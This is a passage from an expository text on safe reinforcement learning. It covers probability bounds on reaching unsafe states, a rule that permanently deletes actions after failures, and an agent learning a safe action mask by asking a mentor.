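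$$\left(\frac{0.41}{0.59}\right)^{30} \approx 0.000018 .$$

To reach the same bound by counting clean runs, the designer would need about 165,000 of them, each long enough to include any late failure. The 9,000 moves are enough only because the designer assumes that all moves are alike. If there is one slippery spot that those moves missed, the bound is wrong.

Real systems rarely have such a simple formula. A designer can train a network as $B$ and check the condition on sampled states, but must also account for the states between the samples and for errors in the estimated averages. If $B$ can rise by up to $\varepsilon$ per step, the bound after $H$ steps becomes $B(s_0) + H\varepsilon$. An error of 0.0001 per step adds 0.1 over 1,000 steps, so the bound can't show that the probability of entering an unsafe state is below 0.1.

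#### Limiting the number of failures

If a zero-risk policy exists, the agent doesn't have to estimate probabilities. Castellano and colleagues regard learning safety with limited failures as a core challenge for real-world reinforcement learning, and yes-or-no labels like those of their critic allow a simple limit on failures. Whenever an action leads to an unsafe state, the agent permanently deletes that action. If a state has no actions left, the agent treats it as unsafe too.

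Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and every run starts in the largest controlled invariant set $\Omega^*$. The rule never deletes an action that is certain to keep the agent in $\Omega^*$, so the agent always has a permitted action at the start. A run can fail only when the agent moves from a state with permitted actions into an unsafe state or a state with none left, and the rule then deletes one more action. The total number of failures, over any number of runs, is therefore at most the number of state-action pairs outside the correct mask.

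The five-state example has two such pairs, action 2 at $a$ and the only action at $c$, so the agent can fail at most twice, whether $c$ leads to $u$ half the time or once in a thousand. The warehouse robot can fall at most once, because it never takes the short cut again after a fall.

The agent never learns whether it has deleted every unsafe action. An action with a one-in-a-million risk may stay in use for years before it fails and is deleted. The rule also assumes that a zero-risk policy exists. If none does, the agent ends up deleting every action it has.

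#### Asking a mentor

When even one failure is too many, the agent needs help before it acts. Suppose a mentor, such as an experienced operator, follows a fixed policy with zero probability of entering an unsafe state. If the agent asks the mentor what to do in each new state and repeats the answer whenever it returns, it needs at most one question per state, and its unsafe probability is zero from the first step. But it earns only the reward the mentor would earn, because it never tries actions the mentor wouldn't take.

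A mentor who knows the correct mask can help more by approving or rejecting the agent's own proposals. With at most one question for each state-action pair, the agent can learn the whole mask and then find the best zero-risk policy. If the mentor sometimes approves a dangerous action, the agent takes on that risk, and checking how often the two agree will not reveal it.

The number of questions to the mentor is manageable only if there are few states or if the agent can safely apply an answer to similar states. If a robot's state is its position on a one-metre track, and each answer holds for positions within half a centimetre, the robot needs about 100 answers. With ten such dimensions, the same spacing requires $10^{20}$ answers. To reuse answers, the agent has to judge which states are similar, and it has no safe way to find out that it judged wrongly.
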